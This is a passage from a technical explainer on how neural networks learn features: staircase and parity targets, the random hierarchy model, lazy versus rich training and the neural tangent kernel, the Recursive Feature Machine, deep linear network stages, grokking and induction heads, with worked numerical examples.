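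Consider a hidden unit whose incoming weights all start at zero, with a smooth activation function φ and a positive weight to the output. By the equations for back-propagation, the push on weight wᵢ is proportional to the average of (target − output) × φ′(z) × xᵢ, where z is the unit's total input and φ′ the slope of φ. At the start, z is zero and φ′(z) is the same for every example. If the network's output is also zero, the push on wᵢ depends only on the correlation between xᵢ and the target. Training on the staircase then proceeds in three stages:

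1. Only x₁ correlates with the target by itself, so only w₁ grows.
2. The slope now varies with x₁, approximately as φ′(0) + φ″(0)w₁x₁. The push on w₂ therefore includes φ″(0)w₁ times the correlation of x₁x₂ with the target, which is 1, and w₂ starts to move.
3. With both weights in place, the slope also contains a term proportional to w₁w₂x₁x₂. Multiplied by x₃, it gives the product x₁x₂x₃, which correlates with the target, so w₃ moves too.

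The argument assumes that the higher derivatives of φ at zero are nonzero. For parity, the first stage never happens, and a unit that starts at zero stays there. Small random starting weights provide a little of the missing signal, but when three of the d inputs are relevant, this signal is only of order 1/d.

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved a version of this contrast for networks with one very wide hidden layer that use each example once. These networks can learn the three-term staircase from a number of examples proportional to d, but not the parity. Any linear method on fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples for both, so the easier terms help only if the features can change during training. The steps happen one after another during training, within a single hidden layer, so building features out of other features does not always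 require a separate layer for each step.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) turns the same idea into a measure called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the target introduces, when the terms are arranged in the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for the staircase and 3 for the parity of three inputs. The number of training steps should grow roughly as d^(leap − 1), where d is the number of inputs, and never more slowly than d itself. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, that is about 100 steps for the staircase and 10,000 for the parity.

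Adding one intermediate term to the target can make it much faster to learn. Learning the parity of ten inputs out of 100 takes an estimated 10¹⁸ steps, but adding the product of the first five inputs to the target reduces the estimate to 10⁸. The general rule is a conjecture, though Abbe and colleagues proved it for a class of functions on normally distributed inputs, with two-layer networks and a modified training procedure.

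The comparison depends on the staircase target including answers to the easier questions. Natural data sometimes include such answers too. A photograph with a wheel is more likely to show a car than one without, so a wheel detector can lower the loss before any car detector exists.

### The random hierarchy model

A staircase is a sum of terms, which is not much like an image or a sentence. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial data with a hierarchy closer to that of natural data. Its random hierarchy model starts from a class label and rewrites it as a short string of high-level symbols, then rewrites each of these as a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m alternative strings, or synonyms, chosen at random when the task is set up, and no string can stand for two different symbols.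 The network receives only the string at the bottom level and must recover the label.

For n classes, Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

P* ≈ n × m^L

training examples, where their criterion for success is a test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. One of their cases has eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms per symbol and three levels, with each symbol rewritten as a pair. The inputs are then eight symbols long, and there are 8⁸ of them, or about 16.8 million. The formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, about 0.02% of the total. Networks with only one hidden layer, which they tested on two-level tasks, needed a number of examples proportional to the total.

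The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. Because the rules are random, a pair of symbols at the bottom occurs somewhat more often in some classes than in others, and its synonyms have the same class frequencies. A network that learns these frequencies can treat synonyms alike, which in effect replaces each pair with a single symbol and shortens the input. In the numerical case, class frequencies differ by about 1/√8 of their average, or 35%. The random error in estimating them from P examples is about √(512/P), which is also 35% at P = 4,096. With far fewer examples, the random error is larger than the differences and hides them. The calculation is approximate and works best for large m.

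Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether trained networks treat synonyms alike by exchanging synonyms in the input and measuring how much each layer's activity changed. The change became small with about the same number of training examples as it took to bring the test error down. Synonyms at the lowest level stopped mattering from the second layer onwards, those at the next level from the third, and so on. The correct features are known in advance in this setting, so this evidence of re-aggregation does not depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture.

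Another version of the task had the same hierarchy but no correlation between low-level strings and classes. Deep networks trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs still did little better than guessing, especially with more than two symbols per level. The smallest case of this version is parity. To learn the task, deep networks therefore need lower levels that carry some information about the answer, not just a hierarchy. In the lazy regime, which the next section explains, deep networks failed to exploit the hierarchy even when the correlations were present.

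Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it gives an estimate of roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has counted the synonyms in photographs, and the estimate is wide enough to make agreement fairly easy. The model also leaves out the ambiguity, errors and differences in feature frequency found in natural data.

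### Backward feature correction

So far, the lower features have come first and the higher ones have built on them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, showed that influence also runs the other way, since training later layers improves the features of earlier ones. Their example is the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The efficient way to learn the target function is for the lower layers to compute x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and for a later layer to add x₃², square the result and scale it. But lower layers trained alone must reduce the whole error with a simpler function, and the best one available may be something like (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes x₃ into a feature that should depend only on x₁ and x₂. If those layers then stay fixed, every later layer has to work with this incorrect feature. If all layers train together, the later layers gradually account for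 the squared term. That term then drops out of the remaining error, so the error signal no longer pushes the lower layers to include x₃, and their feature moves back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained the first nine convolutional layers without the later ones, froze some of those nine, and trained the rest of the network.

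| Early layers kept frozen | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 | 69.8% |
| 7 | 72.3% |
| 5 | 76.2% |
| 3 | 78.6% |
| 1 | 79.9% |
| none | 79.3% |

Freezing all nine lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points, so the features that these layers had learned alone were not the best ones for the full network. Freezing only the first made no clear difference. Joint training changed the weights only slightly, with an average correlation above 0.9 between a unit's weights before and after. This fits the observation by Zeiler and Fergus that lower layers appeared to settle within a few passes through the training data, while upper layers took 40 to 50, though features that look finished in a picture can still need changes that affect accuracy.

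Allen-Zhu and Li's proof covers networks whose units square their inputs, trained with a modified procedure that adds layers in stages. It also assumes that each level of the target contributes much less to the answer than the level below. The lower layers can then learn roughly the right features on their own, and later layers only need to correct them. Allen-Zhu and Li reported that when they removed this gap in experiments, deep networks failed to learn the hierarchy, even though the training targets came from a network with the same kind of hierarchy.

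## When does training change a network's representations, and when does it only reweight them?

A network can fit its training data while its hidden features hardly change. In this case, called the lazy regime, training mainly adjusts how much existing features contribute to the output, much as Rosenblatt's perceptron learned by reweighting fixed association units. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, training changes the hidden representations. The same architecture can train in either regime, depending largely on the size of its initial weights and the scale of its output.

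### One task, two starting points

The smallest example is a network with one input, one linear hidden unit and one output, f(x) = w₂w₁x. Suppose its slope, w₂w₁, must rise by 1 to fit the training data. If the two weights start equal, gradient descent keeps them equal, so each ends at the square root of the final slope.

| Starting weights | Starting slope | Final slope | Final weights | Growth of each weight |
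|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 101 | 10.05 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.005 | about tenfold |

With only one input, the hidden unit can't change what it responds to, only how strongly, so a second input makes the difference between the regimes clearer. Let the network be f = w₂(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), and suppose that to fit the data perfectly, the coefficient of x₁ must rise by 1 while that of x₂ stays the same. If all three weights start at 10, the coefficients go from 100 and 100 to 101 and 100. Both contain the factor w₂, so u₁ ends up 1.01 times as large as u₂, and the hidden unit still responds almost equally to the two inputs. If the weights start at 0.1, the coefficients go from 0.01 and 0.01 to 1.01 and 0.01, so u₁ ends up 101 times as large as u₂, and the hidden unit responds almost only to x₁.

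### The linearised model and the neural tangent kernel

For small changes in the weights, the output of a smooth network is approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σₚ (wₚ − wₚ⁰) · ∂f₀(x)/∂wₚ

where f₀ is the network at the start of training, wₚ⁰ is the starting value of weight p, and the sum runs over all the weights. The right-hand side is the linearised model. It is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, since each derivative can be a complicated function of x. These derivatives act as fixed features, and training only sets their coefficients. Training is lazy if the network stays close to its linearised model throughout.

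In the one-input network with starting weights of 10, each weight increases by 0.05 under the linearised model. The true slope is then 10.05² = 101.0025, almost exactly the target of 101. With starting weights of 0.1, each weight increases by 5, and the true slope is 5.1² = 26.01 instead of the target of 1.01.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described training through a function of two inputs:

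K(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂wₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂wₚ

With a squared-error loss, a small gradient step on the example x′ changes the output for x by about −ε K(x, x′) times the error at x′. The kernel K therefore determines how much learning about one input affects the output for another. For the one-input network, K is (w₁² + w₂²)xx′. Training raises the factor in brackets from 200 to 202 in the lazy case and from 0.02 to 2.02 in the rich case.

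Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the neural tangent kernel approaches a fixed form that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The kernel then stays constant during training, so the network becomes a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The result has several conditions besides width, including an infinitesimal learning rate and additional scaling factors (*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, 2025).

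### Width and output scale

A network can learn even when the activity of each hidden unit hardly changes. Suppose a layer has 10,000 hidden units, each with an output weight of about 0.01, and training shifts each unit's activity by about 0.01 in the direction that helps. The output then changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With n units and output weights of about 1/√n, each activity needs to change by only about 1/√n to have the same effect. Jacot and colleagues pointed out that the individual changes shrink with width but their collective effect remains significant. The weights into the hidden units therefore still contribute to learning in the lazy regime, even though no unit comes to represent anything new.

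Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that infinite width does not have to produce this result. If the output weights are about 1/n, or 0.0001 in the example, each unit's activity has to change by about 1 to have the same effect on the output. A higher effective learning rate for the hidden weights makes such changes possible. Yang and Hu studied a broad family of rules for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width. Whenever training was stable and changed the output, the infinite-width limit either learned features or followed a fixed kernel, never both. The usual scaling leads to a fixed kernel because the learning rate has to shrink in inverse proportion to width to keep the outputs from growing without bound. The theorem covers a fixed number of training steps and does not rule out feature learning in ordinary networks of finite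 width.

Width is also not necessary for lazy training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, multiplied a network's output by a factor α, arranged for the starting output to be zero, and divided the loss by α². When α is large, weight changes of order 1/α are enough to reach the targets, and the linearised model is accurate over such a short distance. For a squared-error loss, they derived the measure

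κ = (distance from the targets) × (curvature) / (slope)²

where slope and curvature describe how the output depends on the weights at the start. A value far below 1 guarantees lazy training, although lazy training can also occur without it. In the one-input network, the distance and the curvature are both 1 and the squared slope is w₁² + w₂², so κ is 1/200 = 0.005 for starting weights of 10 and 1/0.02 = 50 for starting weights of 0.1.

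*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the regimes as the ends of a continuum that depends on both the absolute size of the starting weights and their relative size across layers. Training can also move a network along this continuum. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that, with high probability, random errors in the training targets drive every hidden unit of a wide two-layer linear network out of the lazy regime. The noise gradually shrinks the first-layer weights. In the one-input example, smaller weights also make the linearised model less accurate, which suggests why this shrinkage matters.

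### What feature learning adds

Chizat and colleagues' cleanest comparison used artificial data from a "teacher" network with three hidden units. They trained a larger "student" network on the teacher's outputs, varying only the size of the student's starting weights. In a two-dimensional version with 15 training examples, the training loss fell almost to zero from both small and large weights, but the student's hidden units moved into line with the teacher's three only when the weights started small, and barely moved when they started large. In a version with 100 inputs and 1,000 training examples, the error on new examples grew with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at exactly the error of the linearised model.

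They also trained two widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, normally and with α = 10⁷, which made them behave like their linearised models.

| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet | linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points in test accuracy overstate the value of learned features. The linearised networks did not even fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attributed to a poorly conditioned optimisation problem, in which gradient descent makes very slow progress in some directions. Another method with fixed random features had reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10, only about seven points below the standard ResNet, and a linearised network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4%.

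Yang and Hu found a starker difference with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. They tested the vectors on analogies such as "what is to 'queen' as 'man' is to 'woman'?". After training on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, the infinitely wide feature-learning network answered 43.31% correctly, an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden units answered 42.56%, and the infinitely wide lazy network answered 0.0%. The lazy network's score follows from the theory, because the test uses only the hidden vectors, which keep their random initial values in the lazy limit. Its answer is therefore a random choice from more than 71,000 words. In a second experiment, which kept the trained output layer, the lazy limit of a linear network picked the right handwritten character out of five 41.68% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, but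 the feature-learning limit still did significantly better.

Fixed features can work better than learned ones when they already suit the task. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) reported an average accuracy of 82.70% for regression with the neural tangent kernel and 79.37% for neural networks on 121 tabular classification tasks. This agrees with the view in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) that feature learning helps most when the starting kernel is poorly aligned with the task.

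### Measuring representational change

The size of a weight change does not reliably indicate how much it matters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's freezing experiment, small changes to the early layers' weights made a large difference to accuracy. Researchers therefore also compare the hidden activity.

One common measure, centred kernel alignment, records how similar each pair of inputs looks to a layer before training, does the same after training, and compares the two tables. The same calculation can compare a layer's table with an ideal one in which inputs look similar exactly when their targets are similar, which measures the alignment of the kernel with the task. For a single hidden unit, both measures reduce to squared correlations. The two-input network, with independent inputs of equal variance and x₁ as the target, gives these values:

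| | Starting weights of 10 | Starting weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden activity before and after training | over 0.9999 | 0.51 |
| Alignment with x₁ before training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alignment with x₁ after training | 0.505 | 0.9999 |

Here both measures separate the regimes easily. But the similarity measure ignores overall scale, so in the one-input network it would be exactly 1 even if the hidden activity grew tenfold. It is also an average, which can hide changes that affect only a few inputs. For example, *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compares a lazy and a rich network trained on the same circular classification task. Their representations were almost identical under canonical correlation analysis, another standard measure, but differed in how they locally stretched the space of inputs,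 mostly near the boundaries between classes.

Measuring alignment with the task can miss features that do not help predict the chosen targets, even if they would be useful for another task. Alignment also cannot rise much if the starting features already suit the task.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a layer's activity to predict some property of the input. High accuracy shows that the property is easy to read from the layer, but it may have been just as easy to read before training. For example, with two linear hidden units whose random starting weights point in different directions, a linear probe can recover x₁ exactly before the network is trained. Researchers therefore need to train the same kind of probe on the untrained network for comparison. Even if the probe is more accurate on the trained network, this does not show that later layers use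 the property.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, propose a measure more closely related to classification, called manifold capacity. The activity patterns for all inputs of one class form a cloud, and capacity is high when a few dimensions are enough to separate the clouds. It is approximately (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin and D is their effective dimension. Shrinking R from 1 to 0.5 and D from 10 to 5 would raise capacity from 0.2 to 1. When Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with different output scales, test accuracy rose during both lazy and rich training, but capacity rose more when training was richer. They also found distinct stages and strategies within rich training, which a single lazy-to-rich scale would hide. Most of their analysis covers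 only the last layer.

Another check is the representation's spectrum, which is how its variance is divided among directions. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) gives a theory in which the spectrum follows a power law whose exponent barely changes in the lazy regime. However, the spectrum does not show which features lie along those directions, so two very different representations can have the same spectrum.

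### Feature learning without back-propagation

Radhakrishnan and colleagues, whose work appeared in *Science* in 2024, asked whether a simple rule could describe what the hidden weights learn. Their proposal relates two tables, each with one entry for every pair of inputs to a layer. The first, WᵀW, adds up the products of the pair's weights over all the units they feed. The second, the average gradient outer product, is the average over the training examples of

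∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

where ∇f(x) lists how sensitively the network's output depends on each input to the layer. Their "neural feature ansatz" is that the two tables are proportional in a trained network. Inputs that strongly affect the output would then have large weights, and inputs with little effect would have small ones.

The median correlation between the tables was above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers trained on the 121 tabular tasks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reduced the influence of the random start by starting the first layer near zero and subtracting the starting weights before the comparison. The correlation was higher for narrower networks and smaller starting weights, where other theories also predict feature learning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' proofs cover special cases, such as a single gradient step from zero weights or very wide networks trained one layer at a time.

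If the ansatz is right, the same features should be obtainable without training hidden weights at all. To test this, they built the Recursive Feature Machine from a kernel method that has no hidden layers:

1. Fit the training data, using a kernel that depends on the distance between inputs, with every input counting equally.
2. Calculate the average gradient outer product of the fitted function.
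3. Use it to redefine distance, so that differences along influential directions count for more, and fit the data again.

Repeating the last two steps gives a form of feature learning that does not use back-propagation. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the main direction it found had a correlation above 0.99 with the main direction in the first layer of a trained network. In another test, small photographs of planes and trucks had a star in one corner whose colour gave away the class. The first fit was perfect on the training photographs but only 55.8% accurate on new ones. After further rounds the method relied on the star, and test accuracy reached 100%. An ordinary network trained on the same photographs also fitted them before it learned to use the star. (Kumar and colleagues, as *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) notes, interpret grokking,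 a delayed rise in test accuracy, as a passage from lazy to rich training.)

On the 121 tabular tasks, the Recursive Feature Machine had an average accuracy of 85.37%, compared with 83.76% for the same kind of kernel without feature learning. The gain is modest, but this comparison isolates the effect of the learned features better than comparing a network with a kernel method would.

These results make it unlikely that back-propagation is the only possible cause of the reorganisation, at least in the first layer. A feedback loop seems to be enough. In this loop, the current fit determines which input directions matter, and amplifying those directions changes the next fit. In a network, back-propagation carries out both steps at once. The loop breaks in the lazy regime because the features change too little to affect later training.

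But the average gradient outer product may not be the exact rule. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a different formula from the condition that the loss has zero slope at the end of training. When used in the same kind of kernel method, it reproduces many of the same effects, including high accuracy on tabular data. Similar features are therefore weak evidence for one formula over the other.

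The original Recursive Feature Machine also does not explain how networks build features out of other features. It can stretch and rotate the input before applying a fixed kernel, which corresponds to learning only the first layer of a network. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) extends the method to image patches. For tabular data, first-layer features were enough to match or beat deep networks, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues left open which tasks benefit from learning deeper features.

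## Why can gradual training change behaviour abruptly?

Gradient descent changes every weight a little at a time, by the same rule throughout. But a network's performance can stay flat for most of training and then improve quickly. This is partly because the more a network already uses a feature, the faster that feature grows, a feedback loop like the one in the Recursive Feature Machine. For linear networks, the equation for this growth has an exact solution.

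### Stages in a deep linear network

A deep linear network has at least one hidden layer but no nonlinear function. Although the extra depth does not let it compute anything more, its training is nonlinear, because the effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the relationship between inputs and targets into modes. A mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how much of the relationship it accounts for. (In linear algebra, s is a singular value.)

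Under their simplifying assumptions, each mode trains separately, like the one-input network of the previous section. Its strength in the network is a = w₁w₂, the product of an input weight and an output weight, and training moves a from a small starting value a₀ towards s. Gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − a)/τ and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − a)/τ, where τ is a time scale that shrinks as the learning rate grows. With equal starting weights, this gives

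τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Early in training, a is close to zero, so it grows slowly even though the error s − a is near its maximum. Growth speeds up as a increases and slows again once little error remains. The result is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, this is about 1.33τ for s = 3 and 3.45τ for s = 1. The table shows the strength of each mode as a share of its final value and includes a network with only one layer of weights for comparison.

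| Time | Deep, s = 3 | Deep, s = 1 | One layer, any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

In the one-layer network, each mode has a single weight, which grows at a rate proportional to the error alone. All modes are half learned at the same time, 0.69τ, so the network does not learn them in stages.

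In these equations for the deep network, the weak mode grows independently of the strong one, even though it appears to start later. It grows from the start of training, by a factor of about seven in every interval τ, but is too small to notice for some time. Smaller starting weights lengthen this delay without slowing the rise. With a₀ = 0.000001, the mode with s = 1 reaches half its final value at 6.91τ instead of 3.45τ, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ. The rise therefore looks more sudden compared with the longer plateau before it.

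### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied these equations to networks that learn the properties of living things. For example, a dataset might contain a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The strongest mode, with s = √7 ≈ 2.6, covers what all four share. The next, with s = √3 ≈ 1.7, separates animals from plants. Two more, each with s = 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

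A broad distinction affects more items and usually more properties than a fine one, so it has a stronger mode and the network learns it earlier. Saxe and colleagues derived this order in general for data with a tree-like hierarchy. They also reproduced the learning order of an earlier nonlinear network, which had separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual items last.

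Between two stages, the network can make errors that no training example supports. For example, its output for "salmon can fly" is the sum of the modes' contributions. The shared mode contributes 0.25 because one of the four items flies, and the animal–plant mode adds another 0.25 because one of the two animals flies. The canary–salmon mode eventually subtracts 0.5. With a₀ = 0.001, the output climbs to about 0.38 before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compared such errors with children's false beliefs, for example that worms have bones, and proved that a one-layer network never makes them.

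The theory assumes small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. In the 2013 simulations, a nonlinear network followed similar curves on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the problem. Each plateau corresponds to a saddle point of the loss landscape, where the loss is almost flat but still falls in some direction. Experiments with deep ReLU networks have also found several plateaus, according to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), which analyses how training escapes the first saddle. No one has yet proved that this pattern lasts throughout the training of deeper networks, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

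The stages also depend on the learning rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) discusses spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the optimiser Muon that makes equally large changes along every direction of a weight matrix. In a deep linear network, this method learns all modes at the same time and avoids the saddles. This speeds up training but removes the gradual increase in complexity, and may make the network rely more on spurious features.

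Ordinary networks seem to follow a similar order. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that image classifiers first learn differences between class averages, then which inputs vary together, and only later more complex statistics. It cautions that networks may just learn frequent patterns first, and that in natural data these may also be the simple ones. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which a network learns a mode early because that mode is strong in the data.

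### Grokking

The stages described so far appear in the training loss. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to answer new questions correctly only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models (*Grokking*, 2022). The networks had to fill in the missing entries of a table for an operation such as division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 is 3 modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol that gave the network no information about size or order.

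With half of the division table as training data, the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until 100,000 steps and came close to a perfect score only after nearly a million. This improvement therefore took up most of the run. It looks sudden in the published graph partly because the axis for training steps is logarithmic.

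Grokking was typical when the training set was only just large enough for the network to generalise. When the network was trained on 25–30% of the table for combining rearrangements of five objects, 1% less training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With more data, accuracy on training and test questions rose together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its training examples in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

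### A circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network that had grokked computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It has four attention heads, which bring information about both numbers to the position of the answer, followed by 512 hidden units. Its algorithm turns addition into rotation:

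1. For a few frequencies k, the network represents each number as a point on a circle. With θ = 2πk/113, the number a has the coordinates cos(θa) and sin(θa).
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine the coordinates of a and b to get those of their sum, for example cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa)cos(θb) − sin(θa)sin(θb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(θ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
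4. The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

For example, to compute 100 + 20 with k = 14, each step of one is 14/113 of a turn. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 20 is at 54/113. Their sum is 98/113, which is the position of 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113.

The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With only one frequency, some wrong answer always lies 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer only about 2.6.

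Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. Replacing the activities of 433 hidden units with values from simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3%. These tests gave much more direct evidence than Hinton had for the features of the family-tree network. The designers had specified the sums but had not built in the use of sines and cosines.

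Other networks can solve the task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of frequencies varies with the architecture and that different training settings can lead to different circuits. It proposes that these circuits all share a more abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such features form in a network with a single hidden layer through a "lottery ticket mechanism", named after the idea that some parts of a network have lucky starting weights.

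### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track it through training with two measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the outputs, which tests how well the circuit works by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples, which tests how well memorisation works without the circuit.

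| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit took shape over 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data) in which neither the training loss nor the test loss changed much. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that this progress did not show because, on new pairs of numbers, the weights that memorised the training answers act as noise and outweigh the general algorithm. Suppose the noise adds about 6 points to some wrong answer, while the circuit's advantage for the right answer grows steadily from 0 to 10. Test accuracy stays low until the advantage approaches 6, then rises quickly.

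In the real network, the noise also shrank. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which favours the circuit over memorisation because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights. This internal change was less gradual, as the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed but dropped sharply during cleanup.

### A delayed passage from lazy to rich training

Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' million-step run on division used no weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) also reports grokking with plain gradient descent, in a network with 100 hidden units that learned addition modulo 23. The overall size of the network's weights increased during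 training, so grokking does not require that size to shrink.

"Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" proposes that the network first fits its training data lazily, with its features nearly fixed, and changes those features only later. In its simplest example, the input x has D dimensions and the target is ½(β · x)², which depends only on the component of x along the vector β. The hidden units apply the function φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h². Because ε is small, the network's initial kernel strongly favours linear functions, while the target is purely quadratic. Training therefore begins by fitting a linear function, which lowers the training loss and raises the test loss. Later, the hidden weights turn towards β, and the test loss falls.

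The amount of data determines whether this delay appears. A lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalize on the task, while one that learns features needs closer to D. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the lazy network needs about 10,000 examples and the feature-learning network needs hundreds. Between these amounts, the network can fit its training data with poor features and generalize only once it has better ones. With far more data, the network can fit the training examples only by learning the right function, which agrees with Power and colleagues' observation that the delay disappears with larger training sets.

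Kumar and colleagues tested the idea by varying the output scale α. A larger α made training lazier and lengthened the delay, while a small enough α removed it, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had induced grokking on images, language and molecules. They used large starting weights to induce it on images of handwritten digits, where Kumar and colleagues removed it by lowering α while keeping the weights equally large. The delay therefore depends a lot on how the network and its training are set up. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) calls grokking a special case of a poorly initialised network in the lazy regime.

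More recent theory partly supports this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow drift towards the rich one. But *To Grok Grokking* (2026) states that nobody has rigorously proved, from start to finish, that grokking is a transition between the two regimes. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight size and grokking as well established, but the causal role of weight size as unclear.

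Delayed generalization also does not always require feature learning. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression, which has no hidden features to change, and *To Grok Grokking* proves it can occur in ridge regression, a linear method with weight decay. Conversely, a network can learn features without a visible delay. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) lists three reasons grokking may not appear: training stays lazy, useful features form so early that test performance never lags, or the features that form do not generalize.

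### Induction heads

An abrupt change also occurs early in the training of ordinary language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more of a text. The weights stay fixed while this happens. Their score compares the model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens (words or parts of words).

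Olsson and colleagues trace much of this ability to a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" then carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for positions that "Mrs" came before. It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability of that word as the next one.

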